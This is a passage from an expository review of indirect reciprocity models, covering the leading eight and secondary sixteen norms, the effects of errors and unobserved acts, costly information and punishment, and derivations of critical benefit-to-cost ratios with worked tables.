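Murase and Hilbe (2023) later derived the list mathematically in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, and their derivation shows why the principles are needed. In a cooperative population nearly everyone is good, so a person of either reputation nearly always meets good people. If good donors also helped the bad, reputation would not affect how much help a person receives and nobody would have a reason to protect it, so good donors must refuse bad recipients.

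Justification and forgiveness keep bad reputations from accumulating. Suppose an error gives one person a bad reputation in a population where everyone else is good. That person is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient next. If they are the donor, they can help and become good, which removes one bad reputation. If they are the recipient, the donor refuses to help them. Under Scoring, this refusal makes the donor bad, which adds one bad reputation. Additions then balance removals, and new errors keep raising the total, so half the population ends up bad even when judgements are very rarely reversed. If refusing a bad recipient is blameless, nothing offsets the removals, and the population recovers.

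Together the principles settle five of the eight cases that an assessment rule must cover. The other three all involve a bad recipient, and each can go either way, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. The table shows how they differ. The first three columns of verdicts give the donor's reputation after the act:

| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | What a bad donor does on meeting a bad recipient |
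|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | helps |
| L2, Consistent Standing | bad | good | bad | helps |
| L3, Simple Standing | good | good | good | refuses |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuses |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuses |
| L6, Stern Judging | bad | bad | good | refuses |
| L7, Staying | good | bad | bad | refuses |
| L8, Judging | bad | bad | bad | refuses |

The last column follows from the two before it. Helping a bad recipient is worth the cost to a bad donor only if helping earns a good reputation and refusing does not, which is true only under L1 and L2. Followers of the other six norms are discriminators, who help good recipients and refuse bad ones whatever their own reputation.

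Simple Standing and Stern Judging are the only second-order norms among the eight, because they alone give good and bad donors the same verdict for the same act. Sigmund finds it odd that a bad person can therefore become good just by refusing to help another bad person. The eight cannot include a first-order rule, because an observer who ignores the recipient's reputation cannot condemn refusing a good person and excuse refusing a bad one. Shunning takes the recipient's reputation into account but condemns both refusals, so it is not among the eight either.

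When errors are rare, the free entries make little difference to the level of cooperation, because they all concern bad recipients and the shared principles keep bad recipients scarce. This also explains how norms as different in strictness as Simple Standing and Stern Judging can have the same critical ratio.

### Why a benefit above the cost is enough

All eight norms are stable if b/c > 1, in the limit of rare errors. Simple bookkeeping shows why. Let Anna be good, with b = 3 and c = 1 again, and let her have a turn as donor, one as recipient and another as donor. Everyone else is good and follows one of the eight norms. She can help both times, or refuse once and then return to the norm:

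| Anna's turn | Helps both times | Refuses once, then helps |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | −1 | 0 |
| Recipient | 3 | 0 |
| Donor | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | −1 |

After the third turn Anna is good whether or not she refused, so her one refusal has no further effect. It saved her the cost c = 1 but lost her the benefit b. She had to help someone to regain her good reputation, but she would have helped anyway, since a good donor also helps a good recipient. Refusing leaves her worse off by b − c, which is 2 here and would still be 0.5 if b were 1.5.

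Turns come in random order, so Anna may be donor again immediately and lose nothing, or she may be recipient three times first and lose 9. On average, she is recipient once before her next turn as donor, so her average loss is b. This is the simplest form of Δv, the value of a good reputation, which Glynatsi and colleagues later calculated for norms and error rates in general.

The norm has to make the prescribed act worthwhile in all four situations, and Murase and Hilbe check each one. In Anna's first decision, she is good and meets a good recipient, and helping is worthwhile only if b > c. If she is bad and meets a good recipient, helping costs c and restores her good name one turn as donor earlier than waiting would. The earlier recovery earns her b on average, so the condition is again b > c. If she is good and meets a bad recipient, refusing saves her c and preserves her good name,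 so she gains nothing by helping, whatever the ratio of b to c. The final column of the table above shows the result for the last case, in which a bad donor meets a bad recipient.

A habitual defector does no better than someone who refuses once, because each further refusal as donor saves another c but forfeits another b. The threshold also depends on how a donor regains a good reputation. The sixteen norms that need b > 2c let a bad donor recover by refusing to help a good recipient, which saves a second c.

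### The same number as in 1998

When everyone knows every reputation, the 1998 threshold b/c > 1/q also becomes b/c > 1. Scoring and the leading eight thus have the same critical ratio against defectors, because an unjustified refusal saves c and forfeits b under all of them. They differ in what happens when the rare deviant helps everybody:

| Rare deviant | Scoring | Leading eight |
|---|---|---|
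| Refuses everybody | fails if b/c > 1 | fails if b/c > 1 |
| Helps everybody | succeeds if b/c > 1, given occasional errors | fails if b/c > 1, given occasional errors |

Nowak and Sigmund's formula correctly gives the condition for resisting defectors, but this is the weaker test. Under Scoring, the inequality that makes defecting unprofitable also makes discriminating unprofitable, so raising the benefit-to-cost ratio doesn't solve the problem. The leading eight norms separate defecting from discriminating by judging a refusal according to the recipient's reputation. This doesn't require a higher benefit, but observers must also know that reputation.

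However, the leading eight can have only a very small advantage over unconditional helpers. Suppose observers reverse 2% of judgements, so that 2% of recipients are bad at any time. Under Simple Standing, an unconditional helper is worse off only because they give up c to help each bad recipient. With b = 3 and c = 1, the average loss is 0.02 per turn as donor, compared with the 1.96 that everyone else earns from one turn in each role. Under Stern Judging, helping a bad recipient usually also damages the helper's reputation, which increases the disadvantage to about 0.08. Both disadvantages shrink as the error rate falls and disappear without errors, so the leading eight's advantage over unconditional helpers depends on the same errors that ruin Scoring.

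## Errors, missed observations and punishment, 2009 to 2025

Under the leading eight norms, errors help stop unconditional helpers from spreading, but they also make helping less certain to earn a good reputation. Frequent errors therefore raise the critical ratio above 1, and some kinds of error raise it more than others.

### The price of mistakes

Suppose Anna lives among followers of Simple Standing or Stern Judging and meets a good recipient. As in the calculation for rare errors, a good reputation is worth b to her, so she gains by helping if doing so raises her chance of getting one by more than c/b.

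Suppose intended help fails 5% of the time, and onlookers mistake 10% of refusals for help and reverse 5% of their judgements. If Anna tries to help, onlookers see help 95.5% of the time, including the few failures they mistake for help. After the reversals, she has a good name with probability 0.91. If she refuses, onlookers see help 10% of the time, and she has a good name with probability 0.14. Trying to help raises her probability of a good name by 0.77, so b/c must exceed 1/0.77, or about 1.30.

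The same steps work for any error rates. Trying to help instead of refusing raises the chance that onlookers see help by (1 − μe)(1 − ε), and reversed judgements shrink this difference by a factor of 1 − 2μ. This gives the condition that Glynatsi and colleagues derived for both norms:

b/c > 1/((1 − 2μ)(1 − μe)(1 − ε)).

(Failed help has two further effects, which cancel. Anna saves the cost whenever her own help fails, but a good name also brings her less, because other people's help fails just as often.)

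Reversing 5% of judgements raises the critical ratio to 1.11, as much as mistaking 10% of refusals for help. Reversals have twice the effect because they condemn some helpers as well as clearing some refusers. As μ approaches one half, judgements become random and the critical ratio grows without limit. Glynatsi and colleagues checked the formula numerically at b/c = 1.25. At that ratio, the two norms can tolerate almost 10% of reversed judgements, or almost 20% of either of the other errors, if only one kind of error occurs.

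Simple Standing and Stern Judging assign different reputations to people who help bad recipients. This difference does not affect the threshold, because refusing a bad recipient is the better choice under both norms at any ratio of b to c.

However, Glynatsi and colleagues found that deviating from the norm lowers payoffs more under Stern Judging. They set all three error rates at 10% and compared followers of each norm with the average of the 15 deviant action rules. They suggest that the wider payoff gap may explain why Stern Judging does better than Simple Standing in many evolutionary simulations, since the threshold cannot explain it.

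### Acts that nobody sees

Suppose half of all acts have no witnesses, and an unseen act leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. According to *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, the critical ratio is the same as when every act is seen. A refusal damages a reputation half as often, but the damage lasts twice as long, because the donor's later good deeds also go unseen half the time. If onlookers see a fraction t of acts, a refusal has probability t of being seen and then loses the donor b/t, so the expected loss is still b. The same cancellation occurs under third-order norms, and the amount of help in the population also stays the same.

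This requires people to live long enough, because someone who expects to leave before anyone sees their next act has no reason to repair a bad reputation. It also requires donors to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, dropped the second requirement. In their model, a fraction p of encounters take place in public, where others always see what the donor does. The rest are private, and others learn of a private act only with probability d. Others therefore learn of a fraction t = p + (1 − p)d of all acts. Donors know whether an encounter is public or private. An honest donor acts as a discriminator in both, while a hypocrite acts as a discriminator in public and refuses to help anyone in private.

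In an honest population, a donor who refuses a good recipient in private saves c. With probability d the refusal becomes known, and the donor then loses b at each turn as recipient until somebody sees a good deed, which takes 1/t turns on average. Honesty is therefore stable if db/t > c, or

b/c > t/d.

Hypocrites help one another only in public, so among them a good name brings pb per turn as recipient instead of b. For a hypocrite to find public help worthwhile, the condition is

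b/c > t/p.

The two thresholds move in opposite directions as public encounters become more common:

| Share of public encounters (p) | Chance that others learn of a private act (d) | Critical ratio for honesty | Critical ratio for hypocrisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 1.02 |

Honesty is easiest to sustain when most encounters are private, provided that others sometimes learn what happened in them. A donor with a bad reputation then has to wait a long time for a chance to restore it. When nearly all encounters are public, the next one will probably restore the donor's reputation, so the donor loses little by refusing to help in the occasional private one. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore predict that people will withhold private help when private acts are both rare and hard to observe, and they call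 for experiments to test this.

Observers may also judge public and private acts by different rules, which makes 256 possible norms. Nine of them can support honesty: those that use Simple Standing, Stern Judging or Shunning for public acts and any of the same three for private ones. Hypocrisy is possible under 48 norms, because it needs one of these three rules for public acts but works with any of the 16 rules for private ones. If observers condemn private refusals to help good recipients, hypocrisy also has an upper limit, t/(pd), above which even a small risk of exposure makes private help worthwhile. For p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, that limit is 6.

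Even Scoring can govern public acts, where donors then help everybody, if one of the other three rules governs private acts and donors discriminate there. This more lenient arrangement requires b/c > t/((1 − p)d). For p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the threshold is also 6.

When b/c is low, honesty and hypocrisy can both be unstable. For example, with p = d = 0.3 and b/c = 1.5, the only stable outcome is that nobody helps. This can happen only when b/c is below 2, because one of the two thresholds is always lower than 2.

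### Reputations that nobody knows

Observers need to know the recipient's reputation to judge the donor, but they may not know it even if they see every act. Nakamura and Masuda (2011) extended the question to these observers in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*. In their first version, the donor and the observer both know the recipient's reputation with probability q, and otherwise neither does. The critical ratio is 1/q, as in 1998, because a bad reputation sometimes goes unrecognised and doesn't last longer to make up for the lost information.

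They tested all 8 action rules under all 64 norms that treat unknown recipients as a separate category. The only rule that was both stable and nearly fully cooperative was to help good and unknown recipients and refuse bad ones. The 1998 derivation had assumed that donors give unknown recipients the benefit of the doubt, whereas here it was a result. The norm must condemn anyone who refuses an unknown recipient, because donors would otherwise save c by refusing.

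Missing information can increase helping. When everybody knows every reputation, Shunning leaves half the population with a bad reputation. If half of the reputations are unknown, donors help many bad recipients without realising it and keep their own good reputations, so bad reputations no longer accumulate. With 2% of judgements reversed, hiding half of the reputations raises the share of encounters that end in help from 50% to 98%, but it also doubles the critical benefit-to-cost ratio, from 1.04 to 2.08.

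The problem is harder when the donor may know something that the observer does not. For example, Anna knows that Dan is bad and refuses to help him, but the observer has never heard of Dan. Nakamura and Masuda call a norm suspicious if the observer then condemns her and trustful if the observer excuses her.

Under the suspicious version of Simple Standing, refusing Dan costs Anna her good name with probability 1 − q, the chance that the observer doesn't know him. A good name is worth qb, because later donors recognise it only with probability q. If q(1 − q)b exceeds c, she does better to help Dan, and unconditional helpers spread. The norm is therefore stable only between two limits:

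1/q < b/c < 1/(q(1 − q)).

Trustful norms work at any b/c above 1/q², because a refusal is deterred only if the observer knows that the recipient was good and a later donor knows that the refuser is bad. When q = 1/2, the suspicious version of Simple Standing works at ratios between 2 and 4, and the trustful version works above 4. The suspicious version of Stern Judging works at any ratio above 2, because observers who know Dan's reputation would condemn Anna for helping him. Where trustful norms are stable, they tend to produce more help, so a society with a high b/c has reason to prefer them.

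### Paying for information

The models so far assume that information is incomplete but has no cost. Suzuki and Kimura (2013), in *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*, objected that building reputations takes communication skills and other cognitive abilities, which may reduce fitness. If each discriminator bears a cost k for assessment, a discriminator who doesn't contribute still benefits from the same reputations and is better off by exactly k. These free-riders take over however small k is, and once nobody contributes, there are no reputations to act on.

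Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, proposed collecting the fee in advance. Every round starts with a chance to pay k, and discriminators help only recipients who have both paid and earned a good reputation. A non-payer among them receives nothing. A paying discriminator earns the net benefit b − c whenever help succeeds and the recipient is good, minus the fee. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a share 1/(1 + μe) of people are good, so paying discriminators resist non-payers if

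(b − c)(1 − μe)/(1 + μe) > k.

The critical ratio now depends on the size of the fee relative to the cost of helping. If helping costs c = 1, the fee is k = 0.3 and 1% of intended help fails, b/c must exceed 1.31. Sasaki and colleagues found that under Simple Standing with b/c = 1.5, about 61.5% of all possible starting mixtures of their four strategies led to a population of paying discriminators.

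Their four strategies do not include paying the fee but never helping anybody. The fee does not change how helpers fare against people who do this, since both pay it, so b/c must also exceed the earlier threshold of 1/(1 − μe). At a 1% failure rate this is a much weaker requirement, but it would be the stricter of the two if the fee were tiny or help failed often.

Monitors could also sell information about reputations. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) models two monitors that charge discriminators a fee for this information. Watching people costs the monitors money, and when they don't watch, they make up a record that matches the population average. Their clients vote for the monitor that serves them better, and the less popular monitor copies its rival. This competition can produce reliable monitoring where there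 was none, if there are enough discriminators at the start and they switch monitors more readily than strategies when monitoring is bad.

Monitors who use Scoring fail even if everyone starts out as a discriminator. The critical ratio rises with the cost of monitoring under Simple Standing but not under Stern Judging. However, Stern Judging requires monitors to watch much more closely, and people help less, because the two monitors sometimes disagree about a person and the norm spreads each disagreement to whoever deals with that person next. Nakamura and Dieckmann therefore regard Stern Judging as more robust and Simple Standing as more efficient.

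### Punishment that costs the punisher

If a bad reputation does not deter people enough, a society could make having one more unpleasant. Costly punishment gives the donor a third option, paying α to take β away from the recipient. A punisher here is a donor who helps good recipients and punishes bad ones.

In a population of punishers, someone with a bad name misses the benefit b and also suffers the loss β, so a good name is worth b + β. This makes it easier to deter people from refusing to help. But punishing also has a cost to the donor, so the norm must give donors a reason to do it. Under the most robust punishing norm, donors who refuse to help a bad recipient without also punishing them lose their good name, whereas under Simple Standing they would keep it. If punishing has a lower cost than helping, the norm must also give a bad name to anyone who punishes a good recipient. Otherwise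 donors would keep their good name at lower cost by punishing good recipients instead of helping them.

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, worked out the consequences in 2009 for all 64 second-order norms, assuming that reversed judgements are the only errors. Discriminators are stable if

(1 − 2μ)b > c,

and punishers are stable if

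(1 − 2μ)(b + β) > max(c, α).

The right-hand side contains the larger of the two costs because the reward for a good reputation has to exceed the cost of each action, helping and punishing. With c = 1, α = 0.5, β = 2 and 35% of judgements reversed, the critical ratio is 3.33 for discriminators and 1.33 for punishers.

At b = 2 in this example, punishers are therefore stable and discriminators are not. Yet the punishers earn −0.225 on average from one turn in each role, when they would earn 0 if nobody helped or punished anyone. Whether a deviant does better depends on how much more a good name is worth than a bad one, and β widens that difference. The average payoff depends on how many people have a bad name, because each of them loses β and the person who punishes them loses α. When everybody follows the norm, people get a bad name only through mistaken judgements, so everyone punished is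 innocent.

In terms of the error rate, the average payoffs in this model are

discriminators: (1 − μ)(b − c),

punishers: (1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β).

Discriminators earn more than punishers whenever discriminators are stable, so punishment is worth having only when discriminators are unstable. For b = 2 and the other values above, discriminators are stable if fewer than 25% of judgements are reversed, and punishers are stable if fewer than 37.5% are. But punishers earn less than 0 once reversals exceed 28.6%, so punishment is the best stable arrangement only when between 25% and 28.6% of judgements are reversed. Harsher punishment does not widen this range, and raising β from 2 to 2.5 eliminates it.

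A population may still get stuck with punishment. In a simulation by Ohtsuki and colleagues, one group had a norm that supported punishers and another had one that supported discriminators. But when people could compare payoffs and move between the groups, they quickly settled on the more efficient norm.

### Punishment when refusals are hard to detect

The finding of 2009 depends on reversals that hit innocent and guilty people equally. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, argued that the more realistic mistake is one-sided, because people who refuse to help try to pass their refusals off as help, while helpers want others to notice. If onlookers mistake a refusal for help with probability ε, discriminators are stable if

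(1 − 2μ)(1 − ε)b > c,

and punishers are stable if

(1 − 2μ)(1 − ε)(b + β) > c and (1 − 2μ)(b + β) > α.

The second condition for punishers doesn't contain ε because it concerns donors who avoid the cost of punishing a bad recipient. The norm condemns these donors whether onlookers see a refusal or think they see help.

This kind of mistake clears guilty people and never harms innocent ones. Almost nobody in an established population of punishers has a bad reputation, so donors rarely punish and the average payoff stays close to b − c. The small risk of a severe loss is enough to deter people from refusing to help. Murase suggests that societies may adopt such leniency on purpose, by treating doubtful cases as good and punishing clear offences harshly.

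Unknown reputations have the same effect. If donors and observers know a recipient's reputation with probability q and give strangers the benefit of the doubt, punishers are stable when q(b + β) > max(c, α), according to *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*. The paper likens this arrangement to the legal principle that people are innocent until proven guilty. It also compares the different kinds of mistake, and its formulas give the following results for c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2. Each row has only one kind of mistake, frequent enough to push the discriminators' critical ratio to 3.33. The last column gives the punishers' average payoff at b = 2, where 1 is the payoff if everybody always helps:

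| What goes wrong | Critical ratio for discriminators | Critical ratio for punishers | Average payoff of punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers reverse 35% of judgements | 3.33 | 1.33 | −0.23 |
| 70% of intended help fails | 3.33 | 1 | −0.85 |
| 70% of refusals pass for help | 3.33 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 70% of reputations are unknown | 3.33 | 1.33 | 1 |

Punishers have both their lowest threshold and their worst payoff in the second row. When most help fails, about 41% of people have a bad reputation at any time because of failures they did not intend, and donors keep punishing them. In the last two rows, the threat of punishment is just as effective, but donors almost never have to carry it out.

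Unseen acts do not appear in the table because they leave the discriminators' critical ratio at 1, so punishment cannot lower it. The leading eight also have a critical ratio of 1 when everyone knows all reputations and errors are rare. The condition for punishers is then b + β > max(c, α). Since b exceeds c in any donation game, this condition fails only when α, the cost of punishing, is at least b + β.

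Punishment can still lower the threshold under the sixteen norms that need b > 2c, even when errors are rare. The formulas of Glynatsi and colleagues also cover these norms. A good reputation is worth only b − c under them, because a bad donor regains it without helping. If good donors punish bad recipients, it is worth b − c + β, and the condition for helping becomes b + β > 2c, provided that b − c + β also exceeds α. With c = 1 and α = β = 0.5, the critical ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. When errors are rare, this punishment hardly reduces the population's payoff, because donors seldom meet anyone they have to punish.

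## An exact critical ratio for every public norm, 2023 to 2025

Most of the thresholds so far came from separate calculations for one norm or a small family of norms. In 2023, Murase and Hilbe found the critical ratio of every norm under which nearly everyone helps when errors are very rare. In 2025, Glynatsi and colleagues extended this result to frequent errors and to norms under which people often refuse to help. Their result applies to all assessment rules up to the third order, including rules that involve chance, as long as reputations are public and have only two values. The key quantity is Δv, the value of a good reputation.

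### What a good name is worth

Suppose Anna has a good reputation and Ben has a bad one, but they are otherwise alike, and everyone follows the norm from now on. Δv is how much more Anna can expect to earn than Ben over their many future encounters. It stays finite however long they live, because later acts and errors eventually erase the effect of their starting reputations.

In the next encounter, Anna and Ben are each equally likely to be a recipient or a donor. When they are recipients, Anna usually gets more help than Ben, and the average difference is her extra benefit. Receiving help doesn't change either one's reputation, so Anna's lead in future earnings is still Δv.

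When Anna and Ben are donors, one may help where the other refuses. The extra cost is Anna's average cost minus Ben's, and it can be negative. Observers then judge both acts. Let σ be Anna's chance of having a good name after this turn minus Ben's. Her lead in future earnings shrinks from Δv to σΔv.

Averaging over the two roles gives

Δv = ½(extra benefit + Δv) + ½(−extra cost + σΔv),

and solving for Δv gives

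Δv = (extra benefit − extra cost)/(1 − σ).

The denominator reflects how long the difference between a good and a bad name lasts. If σ is zero, the difference between Anna and Ben disappears after one turn as donor. If σ is one half, it lasts for two turns on average, and Δv doubles.

All three terms depend on the share of people with good reputations, because Anna and Ben meet people with good and bad reputations. For any given norm and error rates, that share settles at the same long-run value wherever it starts.

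### One test for four situations

Now Anna has to decide whether to help. Helping costs her c and leaves her with a good name with some probability. Refusing costs nothing and leaves her with a good name with some other probability. Since a good name is worth Δv more than a bad one, helping is the best act exactly when

(chance of a good name after helping − chance after refusing) × Δv > c.

If the left-hand side is below c, the donor does better by refusing. Glynatsi and colleagues proved that a norm is evolutionarily stable exactly when its action rule prescribes the better act in all four pairings of a good or bad donor with a good or bad recipient. This covers all 15 rival action rules, because each prescribes the worse act in at least one pairing. The proof assumes that nearly everyone follows the same norm, so it does not apply to mixed populations.

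Universal refusal also passes the test at any ratio of b to c. When nobody helps anybody, a good reputation brings no benefit, so Δv is zero and refusing is always better than helping.

### Four norms with the same Δv

Under a second-order norm, observers ignore the donor's past, so σ is zero. If everyone is a discriminator, Anna and Ben help the same recipients, so there is no extra cost either. Donors help Anna and refuse Ben, so Anna's extra benefit is b. Scoring, Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning therefore all have Δv = b.

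The norms differ in how much helping improves a donor's chance of a good name. The table assumes that observers reverse 10% of judgements and make no other errors. An approved act then leads to a good name with probability 0.9 and a condemned act with probability 0.1, a difference of 0.8:

| Norm | Gain in chance from helping a good recipient | Gain in chance from helping a bad recipient | Stable if | Share of good people |
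|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.8 | 0.8 | never | 50% |
| Simple Standing | 0.8 | 0 | b/c > 1.25 | 90% |
| Stern Judging | 0.8 | −0.8 | b/c > 1.25 | 90% |
| Shunning | 0.8 | 0 | b/c > 1.25 | 50% |

A discriminator helps good recipients and refuses bad ones. Helping is worthwhile if 0.8b exceeds c, or b/c > 1.25. Refusing is worthwhile if b times the number in the third column is less than c, which is true at any b/c under Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning.

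Scoring fails the test because 0.8b would have to be greater than c for good recipients and less than c for bad ones. Every other first-order rule also fails because, as Murase and Hilbe put it, the lower and upper limits on b/c coincide.

At exactly b/c = 1.25, helping and refusing yield the same payoff under Scoring, and all action rules earn the same. Glynatsi and colleagues call a norm with this property an equalizer. Observers can create such a tie at higher ratios by making some judgments random, as in Generous Scoring, where they forgive some refusals. For a tie with b = 3, c = 1 and no errors, helping must raise the chance of a good reputation by exactly one third in every situation. Nobody then gains or loses by leaving the norm, so random drift can still move the population away from it.

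Shunning is as stable as Stern Judging, but its followers do much worse. With b = 3 and c = 1, they earn an average of 1 from one turn in each role, compared with 1.8 under Stern Judging. Nobody can profit by deviating, because someone who always refused to help would have a good name only 10% of the time and earn 0.3. Shunning is missing from the leading eight because it produces too little help.

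Stable norms can produce almost any amount of help. Suppose that helping a good recipient earns a good name 60% of the time, refusing one never does, and either act towards a bad recipient earns a good name with probability p. With negligible errors, this norm is stable whenever 0.6b exceeds c, and the long-run share of good people is p/(0.4 + p). At b/c = 3 it is stable for every p, but the share of good people rises from 20% at p = 0.1 to 71% at p = 1. The share can vary this much because the test restricts only the difference between the chances of earning a good name after helping and after refusing, while how often people help depends on the chances themselves.

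### The price of getting a good name back

If errors are very rare and nearly everyone helps, almost everyone Anna and Ben meet is good. This makes Δv easy to calculate for the leading eight and for the sixteen norms that need b > 2c, which Murase and Hilbe call the secondary sixteen.

Under the leading eight, Anna and Ben both help at their next turn as donor, and both have a good name afterwards. The extra cost and σ are zero, so Δv = b, and the test gives the familiar condition b > c.

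Under the secondary sixteen, Ben regains his good name by refusing to help a good recipient. Anna incurs a cost of c on her turn as donor and Ben incurs none, although both are good afterwards. Anna's extra cost is now c, so Δv falls to b − c. Helping is worthwhile only if b − c > c, which means b > 2c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, Anna's accounts under the secondary sixteen look like this:

| Anna's turn | Helps both times | Refuses once, then follows the norm |
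|---|---|---|
| Donor | −1 | 0 |
| Recipient | 3 | 0 |
| Donor | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

Under the leading eight, the last turn in the right-hand column would cost her 1. Under the secondary sixteen it costs her nothing, so refusing once saves her the cost of helping twice. If b were only 1.5, helping both times would give her a payoff of −0.5, and she would do better to refuse.

The sixteen agree with the leading eight about good donors. What defines them is that a bad donor who refuses a good recipient becomes good. This leaves four free verdicts and therefore 2⁴ = 16 norms:

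- a good donor helps a bad recipient
- a bad donor helps a good recipient
- a bad donor helps a bad recipient
- a bad donor refuses a bad recipient

None of the sixteen is a second-order norm, because the verdict on refusing a good recipient depends on the donor's own reputation.

If verdicts are certain and only donors' reputations change, the leading eight and the secondary sixteen are the only stable norms with nearly full cooperation. Murase and Hilbe proved this and confirmed it by enumeration. The sixteen are unstable when b/c is 2 or less, so a search at those ratios finds only the leading eight. No ratio above 2 adds any other norms.

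There is also a case in between. Glynatsi and colleagues consider norms under which a bad donor can regain a good name through a different act, which costs α and does not help the recipient. (In their model this act is costly punishment, but they suggest that here it works more like an apology.) Ben now pays α where Anna pays c, so Δv = b − c + α and the condition becomes

b > 2c − α.

The critical ratio is the same as for the secondary sixteen if an apology is free, and the same as for the leading eight if it costs as much as helping. When helping costs c = 1, an apology that costs 0.5 gives a critical ratio of 1.5. The ratio falls as apologies become more costly because a person gains less by refusing to help if it is harder to regain a good reputation afterward.

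Murase and Hilbe consider the leading eight more natural than the secondary sixteen because people in many cultures expect apologies to be costly. They suggest that human norms may have evolved where b/c was low. This is speculation, because costly apologies could also have become common for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

### How long a bad name lasts

A society can also make a bad name worse by forgiving more slowly. Suppose observers follow Consistent Standing, one of the leading eight, but excuse 30% of refusals to help a good recipient. Anna then loses her good name with probability 0.7 if she refuses. If a bad donor who helps a good recipient still becomes good at once, Δv is b, so helping is worthwhile if 0.7b > c. The critical ratio therefore rises from 1 to 1.43.

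If observers also restore the good name of only 70% of the bad donors who help, a bad name lasts for 1/0.7 turns as donor on average, and Δv rises to b/0.7. The expected loss from refusing is then 0.7 × b/0.7 = b, so the critical ratio returns to 1 because slower forgiveness offsets the excused refusals.

Forgiving even more slowly does not lower the ratio below 1, because a bad donor must also find it worthwhile to help. If observers sometimes condemn justified refusals, bad names can also spread from recipients to donors, and they accumulate if recovery is too slow. To prevent this in Murase and Hilbe's formula, the chance that observers accept a justified refusal and the chance that they restore a helpful bad donor must add up to more than 1. With a 70% chance of restoration, observers can condemn any share of justified refusals less than 70% without bad names accumulating.

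The secondary sixteen gain more from slow forgiveness, since their critical ratio starts at 2. If observers restore a bad donor after only one refusal in ten, Δv is ten times as large, and the condition for helping becomes 10(b − c) > c, which lowers the critical ratio to 1.1. But people who get a bad name by mistake have to wait ten times as long to recover, so about ten times as many people have a bad name at any moment.

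### Staying and Stern Judging with frequent errors

A bad reputation can also last longer because observers decline to reconsider it. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed the Staying norm in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. They argued that observers might prefer not to judge how someone treats a bad person, because the judgment is hard and they may regret either verdict.

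Staying has a lower critical ratio than Stern Judging when errors are frequent. Suppose again that observers reverse 10% of judgements and make no other errors. In the leading-eight version of Staying, observers record a verdict after every encounter. If the recipient is bad, the verdict repeats the donor's previous reputation, but it is still subject to error.

About 89% of people then have a good name in the long run. When Anna and Ben meet one of them as donors, both help and both have a 90% chance of a good name afterwards. The other 11% of recipients are bad, and both Anna and Ben refuse to help them. Anna keeps her good name with probability 0.9, but Ben becomes good only through a mistake, with probability 0.1. Averaged over all recipients, σ is 0.11 × 0.8, or about 0.088. This gives

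Δv = b/(1 − 0.088) ≈ 1.096b.

Under Staying, helping raises the chance of a good reputation by 0.8, so b/c must exceed 1/(0.8 × 1.096), or about 1.14. Under Stern Judging, Ben can restore his reputation by refusing a bad recipient, so σ is zero and the critical ratio is 1.25. The whole difference comes from the one encounter in nine in which Ben could restore his reputation under Stern Judging but not under Staying.

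The formulas of Glynatsi and colleagues give these values for all of the leading eight at the same error rate:

| Norms | Value of a good name | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 (Consistent Standing) | 0.9b + 0.1c | 1.28 |
| L3 (Simple Standing), L4, L5 and L6 (Stern Judging) | b | 1.25 |
| L7 (Staying) and L8 (Judging) | 1.096b | 1.14 |

L1 and L2 come last because bad donors help everybody under these norms. Ben therefore gets help from the 10% of donors who are bad, which reduces Anna's extra benefit to 0.9b. He also has to help bad recipients while she refuses them, so her extra cost is −0.1c. Since c is smaller than b, her saving does not make up for the help he receives.

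Stern Judging matches Staying only if observers always recognise a refusal. When they mistake some refusals for help, a good donor who correctly refuses a bad recipient can lose their good reputation under Stern Judging but not under Staying. Glynatsi and colleagues found that Staying has the widest stable range of the eight norms overall. At b/c = 1.25, Staying can tolerate reversals in almost 15% of judgements, compared with 10% for Stern Judging.

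If observers really abstain, they make no mistakes about encounters with bad recipients. Sasaki and colleagues assumed this, and their equations give a critical ratio of (1 − μ)/(1 − 2μ), or 1.125 for μ = 0.1. The excess over 1 is half the excess under Stern Judging, for any rate of reversals. Abstaining should also take less effort, since nobody has to watch or discuss these encounters.

### Judging the recipient as well

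So far, only the donor's reputation could change in an encounter. But in experiments, people view the victims of selfish acts more favourably than they perhaps deserve. Onlookers may also react the opposite way, concluding from a donor's refusal that the recipient did something bad. Murase and Hilbe therefore let the norm update the recipient's reputation too. There are 1,048,576 deterministic norms of this kind. When errors are very rare, 2,944 of them are stable with nearly full cooperation, not counting those that only swap the labels "good" and "bad".

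The critical ratio depends most on whether a bad recipient becomes good when a good donor refuses to help him. If he does, Ben's bad name lasts for only one more encounter, because he becomes good either by helping as a donor or by being refused help as a recipient. He has a one-half chance of being the recipient and losing b, so Δv is b/2 under the leading eight. Helping is worthwhile if b/2 > c, which gives a critical ratio of 2. Under the secondary sixteen, Δv is (b − c)/2 and the critical ratio is 3.

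The 2,944 norms fall into these classes:

| Verdicts on donors | Bad recipient becomes good when a good donor refuses | b/c must exceed | Number of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading eight | no | 1 | 256 |
| Leading eight | yes | 2 | 512 |
| Secondary sixteen | no | 2 | 512 |
| Secondary sixteen | yes | 3 | 1,024 |
| Like the leading eight, but a good donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad | yes | 2 | 128 |
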